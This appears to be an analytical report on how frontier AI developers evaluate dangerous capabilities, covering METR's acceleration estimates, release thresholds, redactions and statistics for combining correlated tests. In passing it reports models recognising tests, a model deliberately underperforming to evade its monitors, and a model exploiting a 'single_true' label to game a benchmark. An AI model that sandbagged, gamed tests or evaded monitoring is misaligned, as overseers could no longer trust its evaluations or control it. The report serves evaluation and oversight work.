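METR's data on unreleased models may help distinguish the two explanations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone are compatible with a one-off jump but that the internal ones rule it out. He also notes that estimates in Anthropic's recent cards had been rising, with one card giving at least 1.5 and another about 1.7.

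The result depends on which models the analysis includes. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the figure was lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

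*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and METR had found Mythos 5.1 weaker at open-ended ones.

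METR's estimate was very close to Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that meeting this threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that the increase must plausibly be due to automation. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She also noted that Anthropic said in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

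Four days after METR's report, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the threshold did not apply. It had decided the same for Mythos 5.1 because it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of research attributable to AI, and because the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. The second reason is not sufficient on its own, because either condition would meet the threshold, and AI could double the pace of research while still being a poor substitute for a senior scientist.

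Part of the disagreement is about whether the total pace has to double or AI alone has to double it. If the total pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72 times the old one. For AI alone to double the pace at the same 80% share, the total would have to reach 2.25 times. Cotra's reading requires only that the total doubles and that AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic's phrase in the Mythos 5.1 card, an "AI-attributable 2× acceleration", could mean either.

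METR's interval includes 2 and 2.25, so its published estimate doesn't prove that Anthropic crossed the threshold under either reading. But the same interval makes Anthropic's "no" hard to defend as a confident finding. The claim that the company has not observed a doubling is much weaker than the claim that the pace has not doubled, especially since Anthropic acknowledges that its indicators lag and are poor at detecting very recent changes.

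METR was also more cautious than Anthropic about the company's earlier models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because a model can greatly speed up research before the risk of catastrophe becomes high.

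### Are the decisions based on impressions?

Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's decisions about whether a model has reached a threshold as "a function of vibes". He says the company collects a lot of data, sees that the new model is moderately better than the last one, and then decides by feel whether that is enough. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions. For Mythos 5.2, he tentatively agrees that the risk from misaligned behaviour is low, but he strongly rejects the decision about automated AI research.

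The Mythos 5.1 card supports much of his description. The automated biology scores mostly exceeded their thresholds, so Anthropic based its negative conclusion on reviewers' written assessments. For AI research, it gave the most weight to its own staff's opinions of the model. The card did not specify how much more original or reliable a model would have to be to change the conclusion.

Yet Mowshowitz most firmly rejects the decision tied to the clearest number. Anthropic and its critics all refer to a doubling, but they disagree about the starting period, which models to include and how much of the gain to credit to AI. A numerical threshold limits a developer's discretion only if the developer also fixes the method of measurement in advance.

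Anthropic could have done this for its index by specifying the comparison period and the models, and by deciding whether the middle of the interval or its upper end had to stay below 2. METR's estimate would have triggered the threshold if the limit applied to the upper end, but would have stayed just below it if the limit applied to the middle.

### What outsiders can check

The evidence that most influenced Anthropic's decisions is also the hardest for outsiders to verify. Readers of the Mythos 5.1 card can compare published figures, such as 0.58 and 0.221, but they can't examine the staff's experiences with the model or the redacted measures of research progress.

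METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered the staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and because earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not made public, including internal test suites and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

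METR saw much more in the autumn, but the public didn't, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see which kinds of evidence are missing, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence contains.

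*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes donations and accepts no payment from the companies it assesses. This makes METR easier to trust, but it depends on those companies for access and for free use of their models.

Redaction can also change the impression a conclusion gives. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above 2 was plausible. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public sentence was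 accurate as a best guess, but it hid how close the guess was to the threshold and how uncertain Anthropic was.

Some gaps in release assessments don't involve commercial secrets. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examined what the Mythos 5.2 card discloses about the model recognizing that it is being tested. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated behaviour audit, Anthropic's analysis linked this recognition to a choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

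Readers need that estimate to interpret the audit. Suppose the model misbehaves in 1% of the transcripts where it acts on the belief that it is in a test, and in 3% of the others. The audit would then find misbehaviour in about 2.1% of all transcripts (0.43 × 1% + 0.57 × 3%), while the rate in real use could be 3%. If recognising a test had no effect on misbehaviour, the 2.1% would need no correction. Anthropic could measure the effect by making the same scenarios look more or less like tests and comparing the results, and could publish those results without revealing anything about how it trains its models.

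## Turning mixed results into one judgment

A release decision needs a yes or a no, but the tests behind it often disagree. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports four automated tests of laboratory troubleshooting, which OpenAI uses to judge whether a model could help a novice create a known biological threat. Astra scored above OpenAI's warning level on three tests and below it on the fourth, and OpenAI treated the model as having reached the threshold for this capability. Another developer could have decided the opposite from the same scores, because the decision also depends on how the developer combines them.

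### Cheap tests first

Developers usually test in stages, though the stages often overlap. They run automated tests on every model and save expert panels and uplift trials for the models that those tests can't clear. The Frontier Model Forum arranges its three types of assessment in this way. For a model behind the frontier, a comparison with an earlier model is usually enough and takes days. If it isn't enough, the developer checks whether the model lacks a skill that an attacker would need, which takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. If the model lacks no such skill, the developer may have to simulate the threat, which can take months, as it did in the laboratory trial with 153 novices.

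According to the Forum, a developer may skip even the first stage for models trained with less than a set amount of computing power. This exemption doesn't cover specialized models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two stages. OpenAI first runs Scalable Evaluations on every covered model. These are automated tests with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, then reviews the results. It can decide whether the model has reached the capability threshold or ask for a Deep Dive, such as expert red teaming or a laboratory study. The current version dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026. The company announced in August that it would revise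 the framework, but still used it to classify Astra in September.

Anthropic applies the same logic when it omits uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier.

### What the first stage can miss

A second stage that tests only the models flagged by the first can't find the dangerous ones the first stage missed. Suppose a developer tests a set of model versions, 10 of which have a dangerous ability. The automated stage flags 7 of those 10, and the second stage recognizes 95% of the dangerous versions it sees. Together they find fewer than 7 of the 10, and even a perfect second stage would find only 7.

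Suppose the developer lowers the score that triggers further testing, so that the first stage flags 98% of the dangerous versions and 40% of the harmless ones. The two stages then find about 9.3 of the 10 dangerous versions on average, but about 46 versions need the expensive tests instead of 16. Anthropic favoured this trade-off in a proposal for third-party testing. It called for a fast, broad automated stage biased towards avoiding false negatives, followed by a more thorough test, probably led by experts, if the first stage finds problems.

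A lower trigger helps only if dangerous models score close to it, and refusals can push a model's score far below it. On a test of hands-on laboratory know-how with an indicative threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63%. When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as successes, the score rose to 90%. A developer that screened on the raw score would have cleared the model on that test.

Deliberate underperformance could have the same effect. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do worse on tests without the monitors detecting it. For models that might do this, OpenAI's framework calls for either elicitation that overcomes the underperformance or a conservative upper limit on what the model could have scored. The Frontier Model Forum says an unexpectedly low score can be a reason for more testing, since it may come from a faulty set-up or a model holding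 back.

Omitting uplift trials carries a similar risk. Before skipping a trial, Anthropic has to establish that the model doesn't advance the frontier, and if it relies on automated tests for this, nobody will discover when those tests are wrong. For instance, a new model might score no higher than its predecessor on virology questions but explain its answers more clearly, so that novices make fewer mistakes.

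A developer can find out how much the first stage misses by giving some of the cleared models the second stage anyway. OpenAI says it uses periodic Deep Dives to validate its automated tests. Choosing the models at random would make the check more informative, but a developer releases so few models that it would learn slowly. If it examined 10 cleared models and found nothing wrong, up to 26% of the models it clears could still be dangerous.

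### Four rules for combining scores

These are Astra's results on the four troubleshooting tests. OpenAI based each indicative threshold on the performance of human experts.

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Counting refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions, some with images | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
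| Hands-on know-how | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra would have reached the threshold if any one test were enough to trigger it, but not if all four were required. It would also have reached it under an equally weighted score, because it averaged 15 points above the indicative thresholds with refusals counted as successes, though only 2 points above on the raw scores. The fourth option is a written argument that cites evidence for each claim, and its conclusion would depend on how much the writer trusts each test.

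To see how the rules affect errors, suppose four tests err independently, and each triggers for 80% of models that have reached the threshold and 10% of models that haven't.

| Rule | Models at the threshold that it misses | Models below the threshold that it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Any one test | 0.2% | 34% |
| Weighted score: at least two of four | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Weighted score: at least three of four | 18% | 0.4% |
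| All four tests | 59% | 0.01% |

The independence assumption matters a great deal. If the four tests always gave the same result, every rule would miss 20% and wrongly flag 10%, and the developer could have run just one test.

The any-one rule makes sense when a threshold can be met in more than one way. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The rule also suits a first stage, where a false alarm only leads to more testing. But every extra test adds false alarms, which gives a developer a reason to run fewer tests. With ten tests like those above, the rule would flag 65% of the models below the threshold.

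Requiring all the tests to trigger looks reckless in the table, where they all measure the same ability. It makes more sense when each test measures a different skill that an attacker needs. The Frontier Model Forum's bottleneck assessment works like this, because a model that lacks one essential skill leaves the attacker with an obstacle. But one faulty test, or one skill that experts wrongly thought essential, can lead evaluators to clear a dangerous model. For Astra, the decision would have rested on the published procedures, and even there the adjusted score of 45.4% is barely distinguishable from the 54% mark, because the margin of error from 108 questions is about 9 points.

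A weighted score reflects how far a model is above or below each mark, and no single test determines it. However, an excellent result on one test can hide the lack of an essential skill, and somebody has to choose the weights. If the published procedures counted for three-quarters of the total, Astra's average would fall just below the indicative thresholds. Anthropic uses such a pooled index to track the pace of its progress, but not to decide whether a model has reached a biological threshold.

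Both companies make their final decisions by written argument, which can include qualifications that a count of passed tests would omit. OpenAI's framework allows for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and Anthropic relied on reviewers' written assessments for Mythos 5.1. Astra passed three of four tests, but OpenAI noted that two of those three may be saturated. It classified the model as High as a precaution and added that laboratory uplift studies might change that conclusion.

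A written argument has no row in the table because its error rates depend on the people who write and review it. A careful writer can reduce both kinds of error by discounting a broken test, but a writer who wants to release the model can discount inconvenient tests. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to publish which results would rule an ability in or out. Some developers also appoint internal reviewers to challenge the assumptions, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Developers could go further and have one person argue from the same scores that the model has reached the threshold and another argue that it hasn't.

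### Updating by likelihood ratios

A count of passes treats every pass as equally informative. The likelihood ratio measures how informative a result really is:

likelihood ratio = chance of the result if the model has reached the threshold/chance of the result if it hasn't.

The odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Suppose a developer puts the probability that its model has reached the threshold at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. Of models that have reached the threshold, 90% score above the mark on the test, as do 30% of models that haven't. A score above the mark has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3, or 3, so the odds become 3 to 4 and the probability rises to 43%. A score below the mark has a ratio of 0.1/0.7, or 1/7, and lowers the probability to about 3%.

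Suppose a second test has the same properties as the first, and its errors are independent of the first test's. If the model scores above the mark on one test and below it on the other, the combined ratio is 3 × 1/7, and the probability falls from 20% to about 10%. It falls because a low score on these tests is stronger evidence than a high one.

If the model scores above the mark on both tests, multiplying the ratios gives odds of 9 to 4, or 69%. This is too high if the tests share a weakness. For example, they might use the same question format or draw on the same text that leaked into the training data. A model below the threshold that passes the first test for such a reason will often pass the second too. Suppose that among the models that pass the first test, 95% of those at the threshold also pass the second, but so do 75% of those below it. The second pass then has a ratio of only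 0.95/0.75, or 1.27, and the probability rises from 43% to 49%. Each test still has a ratio of 3 when used alone, but it is a mistake to multiply the two as if the second result were entirely new information.

Saturation weakens a high score in a similar way. If 95% of models at the threshold and 90% of those below it pass a test, the likelihood ratio for a pass is 1.06, so passing is almost no evidence that a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI's doubts about two of its tests therefore matter more than the three-to-one count.

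Nobody knows these ratios precisely. Estimating them requires models whose real-world effect researchers have already measured by a better method. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using results from realistic threat simulations to calibrate cheaper tests, but few such results exist. If the ratio of 3 in the example could be anything from 1.5 to 6, the probability after one pass ranges from 27% to 60%. The calculation is still useful for checking an argument, because the writer has to state how often a harmless model would have produced the same result.

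A developer also doesn't need to be sure a model is dangerous before adding safeguards. If missing a dangerous model would do 20 times as much harm as imposing unnecessary safeguards, safeguards are worthwhile whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1/21, or about 5%. The 10% probability from the mixed result above would be enough to justify them.

OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. More than three weeks before it gave a final classification, the company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, as its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced.

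### When two tests disagree

A developer should begin with refusals and elicitation, since these are easy to check and can reverse a result. Astra's scores on the 60 know-how questions correspond to 38 right answers, 6 wrong ones, and 16 refusals or evasions. The 90% figure counts all 16 as successes, which is the most cautious assumption. But even if Astra got only 86% of those 16 right, the same rate as on the questions it answered, it would still score above the 80% mark. That estimate could be too high if the model tended to refuse the harder questions. Testing a helpful-only version would settle this, and OpenAI used one for its tests of the Critical biological threshold.

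The two tests may also measure different things, in which case both results can be right. For example, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes safety evaluations as measuring a model's propensity to cause harm, so a reassuring result on one doesn't conflict with a high score on a capability evaluation.

Astra's results on the two tests of laboratory procedures are harder to explain. In both, the model must find and fix errors, yet Astra scored below the mark on published procedures and above it on unpublished ones. Memorization would produce the opposite pattern. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI based the two marks on separate groups of 19 and 12 experts. In a group of 12, the score that separates the top fifth depends on two or three people. The Frontier Model Forum treats very uneven performance on similar tasks as a possible sign of a flawed assessment.

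When tests of the same ability still disagree, the test closest to the claim deserves the most weight. The Critical cybersecurity threshold concerns unknown flaws in well-defended systems, so benchmarks built from known flaws are only indirect evidence of whether a model meets it. OpenAI reports that in expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. These results are close to what the threshold describes, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the experts tested two.

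The most realistic test may be small or old, so closeness to the claim shouldn't be the only consideration. The 2025 laboratory trial is closer to the claim about novices than any of OpenAI's four question sets, but it was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate, and it used models more than a year older than Astra. It would be a mistake to give its result precedence over those of the newer tests.

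If several explanations remain, the developer should commission a test for which the explanations predict different results. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, for example, could have come from skill or from having seen the flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a version with 20 flaws disclosed more recently. If memorization had produced the perfect score, Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol should have mostly disappeared on this version. Instead, Astra ran its own code on the target much more often than Sol did. It also found two previously unknown flaws, which it can't have memorized.

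Memorization may still explain part of Astra's drop from 100% to 39% between the two versions. To check, OpenAI could test both versions on an older model trained before any of the flaws became public. That model couldn't have memorized the flaws, so its score should drop only if the flaws are harder.

Experts could test whether the weakness in laboratory procedures is real by rereading the 59 or so answers that the grader marked wrong on the published set. At ten minutes an answer, this would take about ten hours. If they accepted many of the answers, the grader or the answer key would be at fault, and if they rejected nearly all, the weakness would probably be real.

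Outside evaluators can also help resolve disagreements between results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes their work as additional evidence for claims about critical capabilities, and the Frontier Model Forum lists independence of method among the benefits of outside evaluation. That independence matters most for resolving a disagreement, because a team that reruns the developer's own benchmark will reproduce its flaws.

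### Should developers fix thresholds in advance?

If a developer chooses its mark after seeing the scores, nobody can tell whether it set the mark to fit the threat or to fit the model's results. Choosing the analysis after seeing the scores is just as harmful. Suppose a test has four defensible scoring methods, each of which would wrongly clear a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the methods err independently, a developer that picks the most reassuring result will wrongly clear 34% of dangerous models.

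Preregistration removes this freedom by having evaluators write down their methods, scoring rules and planned analysis before they begin. The Frontier Model Forum says it can prevent evaluators from fishing for particular results and gives others time to review the method. The Forum also warns that preregistration may sometimes be undesirable, because evaluators often discover a test's flaws only while running it.

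That happened with one of OpenAI's tests for the Critical biological threshold. The model had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one in each group would. OpenAI learned from the transcripts that some intermediate versions of its model had worked this out from a label in the test software containing "single_true". A model that knows this can score 20% by guessing, not far below the 30% indicative threshold. OpenAI retired the test, partly for this reason. A developer that had promised to stick to its original plan would have had to keep counting it.

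A mark can also be arbitrary even if the developer sets it early. OpenAI and Anthropic both use a virus-shell test from Dyno Therapeutics. Astra scored 0.528 on OpenAI's version, below OpenAI's preliminary mark of 0.600. Anthropic's mark is the score of a simple method based on ESM-2, which gets 0.288 on OpenAI's version. Astra would probably pass by Anthropic's standard, though the comparison is rough because the set-ups differ. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set the marks for its three newer tests, and it still expects to change them.

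These are good reasons to allow corrections, but corrections can gradually weaken a commitment. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three troubleshooting tests on which Astra exceeded the mark, which would leave one result above the mark and one below it. It would be better to keep the last results from those tests on the record when assessing the next model, as with the chart-making task that Epoch AI dropped.

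The policies that contain the thresholds change too. Anthropic put three new versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. It publishes each version with the changes marked, so outsiders can at least see them. A developer could make the commitment firmer by applying the old version to any model already in testing.

Developers have more reason to commit in advance to the combining rule than to the individual marks. A flaw found during testing usually affects one test, and it rarely justifies switching from requiring that any one test exceed its mark to requiring that all four do. Yet OpenAI's framework sets a mark for each automated test without specifying how many tests must exceed their marks. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state what would prove their conclusions wrong and whether they preregistered those conditions, which would cover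 the rule as well as the marks.

A developer could let its own staff make a test's mark stricter at any time but require an outside reviewer's agreement to loosen the mark or drop the test. It would then publish the result under both the old and the new version. A reviewer who saw "single_true" in a transcript would readily agree to drop the protein test.

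## How many distinct evaluations are enough

A developer should count independent sources of evidence, meaning sources that are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason, rather than evaluations. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 used 22 capability evaluations, and OpenAI used four automated tests to judge whether GPT-6 Astra could help a novice in the laboratory. Neither count shows how much evidence the company had, because several tests can share a flaw. For example, one question set and one laboratory trial may provide more evidence than 20 question sets.

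### The effective number of tests

Suppose a developer averages the scores from n tests. The scores all have the same variance, and any two tests have the same correlation r, which is 0 if their scores are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of the average is then the variance of one test multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For independent tests, it would be the variance of one test divided by n. Comparing the two gives the number of independent tests that n correlated ones are worth:

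effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

Twenty tests correlated at 0.8 provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent tests (20/16.2). Five tests correlated at 0.3 provide about as much as 2.3 (5/2.2), so the smaller set contains nearly twice as much evidence.

| Number of tests | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.88 | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 2.27 | 1.67 | 1.19 |
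| 10 | 2.70 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 2.99 | 1.90 | 1.23 |
| No limit | 3.33 | 2.00 | 1.25 |

The last row is 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.8, all the tests after the first together add at most a quarter of a test.

If some pairs of tests are more alike than others, the formula still works using the average correlation, but the result may hide a poor choice of tests. Suppose nine of ten tests are near-copies that correlate at 0.9 with one another and at 0.2 with the tenth. The average correlation is 0.76, so the ten are worth 1.3 independent tests. Keeping only the tenth and one of the nine would leave two tests worth 1.7 independent tests. The smaller set is better because the near-copies make up nine-tenths of the larger set's average. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) describes a milder case, in which an equal average of 12 benchmarks gave pointing twice the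 weight of spatial reasoning about video, only because two of the benchmarks tested pointing.

For a release decision, the most important correlation is between the tests' errors, because the danger is that all the tests wrongly clear the same model. Researchers can rarely measure this correlation, since they would need to know each model's true ability, so they measure how closely scores correlate across models instead. Two accurate tests of the same ability will have highly correlated scores even if they share no errors. A high correlation between scores therefore shows that the tests measure similar abilities, but not that they would make the same errors.

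### How far scores reduce to one dimension

Benchmark scores overlap a great deal. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 12 benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, using the 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) that had a score on every benchmark. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, which makes the 12 equivalent to about 1.2 independent tests. In a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture the most variation between models, a single combination captured 79% of the variation.

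Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks in its own collection. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 for those in different categories. Choosing the second benchmark from another category helps only a little, because two tests correlated at 0.68 are equivalent to 1.19 independent ones, compared with 1.12 for two correlated at 0.79.

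A benchmark's category labels are a poor guide to how many abilities it measures. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) applied a measure called the participation ratio to 22 benchmarks. For equally correlated tests, this ratio equals the formula above with r² in place of r, so it is higher. For 20 tests correlated at 0.8, it is 1.5 instead of 1.2. Even so, a leaderboard with six scores had a ratio of only 1.7, and a test with 20 categories of function calling (using outside software tools) had a ratio of 1.5. BigCodeBench, which has one label, practical coding, had a ratio of 29, though only eight or nine of its dimensions were larger than chance would produce.

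Averaging overlapping scores can also put a model first overall when many others beat it in one subject. The model that led the six-score leaderboard under equal weights ranked 441st of 4,576 in mathematics.

These correlations depend heavily on which models the researchers include. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, which pushes the correlations up. In Zhu's data, the dominant factor closely tracked release date. Adjusting for release date cut its share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the interval around that drop included zero.

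A developer usually compares its new model with other recent models, and benchmark scores are probably less correlated within that group. Suppose general ability accounts for 79% of the variance in each score and something specific to the benchmark accounts for the other 21%, so that any two benchmarks correlate at 0.79. If the standard deviation of general ability is half as large among recent models and the benchmark-specific variance is unchanged, the variance from general ability falls to a quarter of 0.79, or 0.1975. The correlation then falls to 0.1975/(0.1975 + 0.21), or 0.48, and the same 12 benchmarks are equivalent to 1.9 independent tests instead of 1.2.

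The correlation between two benchmarks can even change direction depending on which models are included. Sha and Zhao found that scores on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, had a correlation of about 0.5 across all 4,576 models but −0.64 within a selected group of 188. A developer that dropped either benchmark as redundant would have lost information about models like those 188.

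Researchers also disagree about how many smaller dimensions exist beneath the main one. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found that a few factors captured most of the structure in 60 models' scores on 44 benchmarks. Zhu puts the number at eight and cites an earlier study that found three. The counts differ partly because researchers use different rules for deciding when a factor is large enough to count.

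*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a higher count, finding that 12 of 54 benchmarks contribute independent signal. The procedure started with the benchmark least correlated with the others, then added benchmarks whose correlation with those already chosen was below 0.7. This is a loose definition of independence, since two benchmarks correlated at 0.69 count as two but are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

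A developer that chooses the least correlated benchmarks may also end up with the least reliable ones, because noise lowers correlations. If two tests would correlate at 0.9 without noise, but half the variance in each test's scores is noise, the observed correlation is only 0.45. The developer should check that each test gives similar results when repeated before treating it as a separate source of evidence.

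Tests of dangerous abilities may overlap as much as general ones, but the evidence is thin. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, reports that 95% of the variation in scores on 23 tasks lay along one axis. The audit covered only ten models and seems to have standardized each model's scores across the tasks. If so, the axis may mostly reflect that the models tend to score low on the same tasks, which would be little evidence that the tasks rank the models in the same order.

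### The case for one capability index and its limits

If one dimension explains most of the variation in scores, a developer could combine them into a single number. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this for 39 benchmarks. Epoch AI gives each model one ability score and fits a curve for each benchmark that predicts a model's result from that score. The index can therefore compare models that took different tests, and it remains useful after individual benchmarks saturate.

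A simple index predicts surprisingly well how models score on benchmarks left out of it. When Zhu hid each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work in turn, the average score on the other 11 explained 77% of the variation in scores on the hidden one. If a model scores much lower than predicted on a test, its developer could check that test for faults.

The same results show why an index is a weak basis for clearing a model. Zhu's predictions were typically off by about 0.47 standard deviations. If those errors follow a normal distribution, a model with a predicted score half a standard deviation below a threshold has about a 15% chance of exceeding it. Several factors together also predicted the hidden scores somewhat better than one average, explaining 81% of the variation. The single average did better with prediction methods based on decision trees, but those methods fitted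 the data worse overall.

Uneven abilities matter more for a release than for a leaderboard, because a capability threshold concerns one ability. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialized model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its field. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also says that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities.

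The differences may be growing. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the main component explained 92% of the variation across four benchmarks in 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after models trained to reason at length arrived. The later figure comes from only four models, so it is very weak evidence.

The ranking can also depend on the budget. Mang and colleagues fitted a version of Epoch's index to their 48 computer science tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led at very small budgets per run, and Claude Opus 5.5 led at the largest budgets. DeepSeek's lead depended on how they priced its tokens. An index measured at one budget may therefore be a poor measure of what an attacker could do with a much larger or smaller one.

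How well an index can substitute for missing tests depends on why the scores are correlated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability improves everything a model does. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

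Epoch AI found what it calls weak evidence for the contingent explanation. The next largest component after the general one was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics, as the Claude models of the time were.

If the contingent explanation is right, an index is less useful for dangerous abilities, because specialized training could raise one of them sharply while hardly moving the index. But the developer knows what it trained the model to do, so it can add direct tests of any ability that its new training data might have improved. An index is best used to decide whether a model is far enough behind the frontier to need less testing. For a model at the frontier, the developer needs direct evidence about each threshold.

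### A blind spot shared by coding benchmarks

A statistical analysis of scores can't reveal an ability that none of the tests require. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) adds that even an ability the tests do require will go undetected if the models in the sample don't differ enough in it.

Coding benchmarks share a gap of this kind. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveyed the 26 coding benchmarks that developers used in 39 major model releases between October 2025 and October 2026. Twenty-four of them specified the required behaviour in advance and checked only whether the model's code produced it. The other two checked whether code did what its authors intended, but not whether the intention was sound. A developer could run all 26 and learn very little about whether the model can work out what a program ought to do.

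To test that ability, SLR-Eval uses 58 design proposals from open-source projects such as Linux and Kubernetes, which assigns computing jobs to machines. One Kubernetes proposal was meant to start groups of related jobs together, but two groups could each take half the processors they needed and then wait for each other forever. The agents had to find faults like this and suggest changes, and model judges compared their answers with expert reviewers' comments.

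The best of 23 agents used Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 0.447 out of 1. All 23 agents missed the same 35.6% of the experts' points. By contrast, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks specify the required change, had reached 97% by September 2026.

The two scores aren't directly comparable. Each design discussion had 15 reviewers on average, and agents got no credit for a valid criticism that no reviewer had made, so a single human expert would probably also score well below 1. The low scores are still consistent with Kirgis and colleagues' finding that agents could do the engineering for a research project but made poor choices about what to pursue. A developer that judged progress towards automated AI research from the 26 benchmarks alone would not see this weakness or notice when it disappeared.

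### When one cause defeats every test

Even tests of quite different tasks can share errors because of how the developer runs them. If one team writes the prompts and tools for every automated test, a missing tool or a low limit on reasoning time will lower all the scores. A model that recognizes tests and deliberately underperforms would also lower them all.

Past correlations can't show whether two benchmarks will fail together when a model recognizes that it is being tested. The benchmarks might correlate at only 0.3 across 50 older models, none of which recognized tests, and still both fail on the first model that does.

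Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous ability 30% of the time, and their misses are independent. All three will miss it 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the time. Now suppose that, in addition, a shared cause defeats all three 10% of the time. The joint miss rate becomes

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.3³ = 0.124,

or about 12%. A fourth test of the same kind lowers it only to about 11%, and no number of similar tests can bring it below 10%.

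| Tests | Chance that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| Three similar tests | 12.4% |
| Four similar tests | 10.7% |
| Three similar tests and one that the shared cause doesn't affect | 3.7% |
| The same, but the different test misses half the time | 6.2% |

The last row is the most useful for planning because it shows that a mediocre test of a different kind reduces the joint miss rate much more than another good test of the same kind. That is a reason to pay for expert review or a small trial even when their results are noisy.

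The developer can also make the shared cause less likely. If better elicitation halves its probability to 5%, the original three tests all miss 7.6% of the time. To find weak elicitation, the developer can have a second team write its own prompts and tools without seeing the first team's. If the second team gets much higher scores, the first team's results were too low. If the scores are similar, both teams may still have made the same mistake, but that is less likely than before.

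### The cost of too many tests

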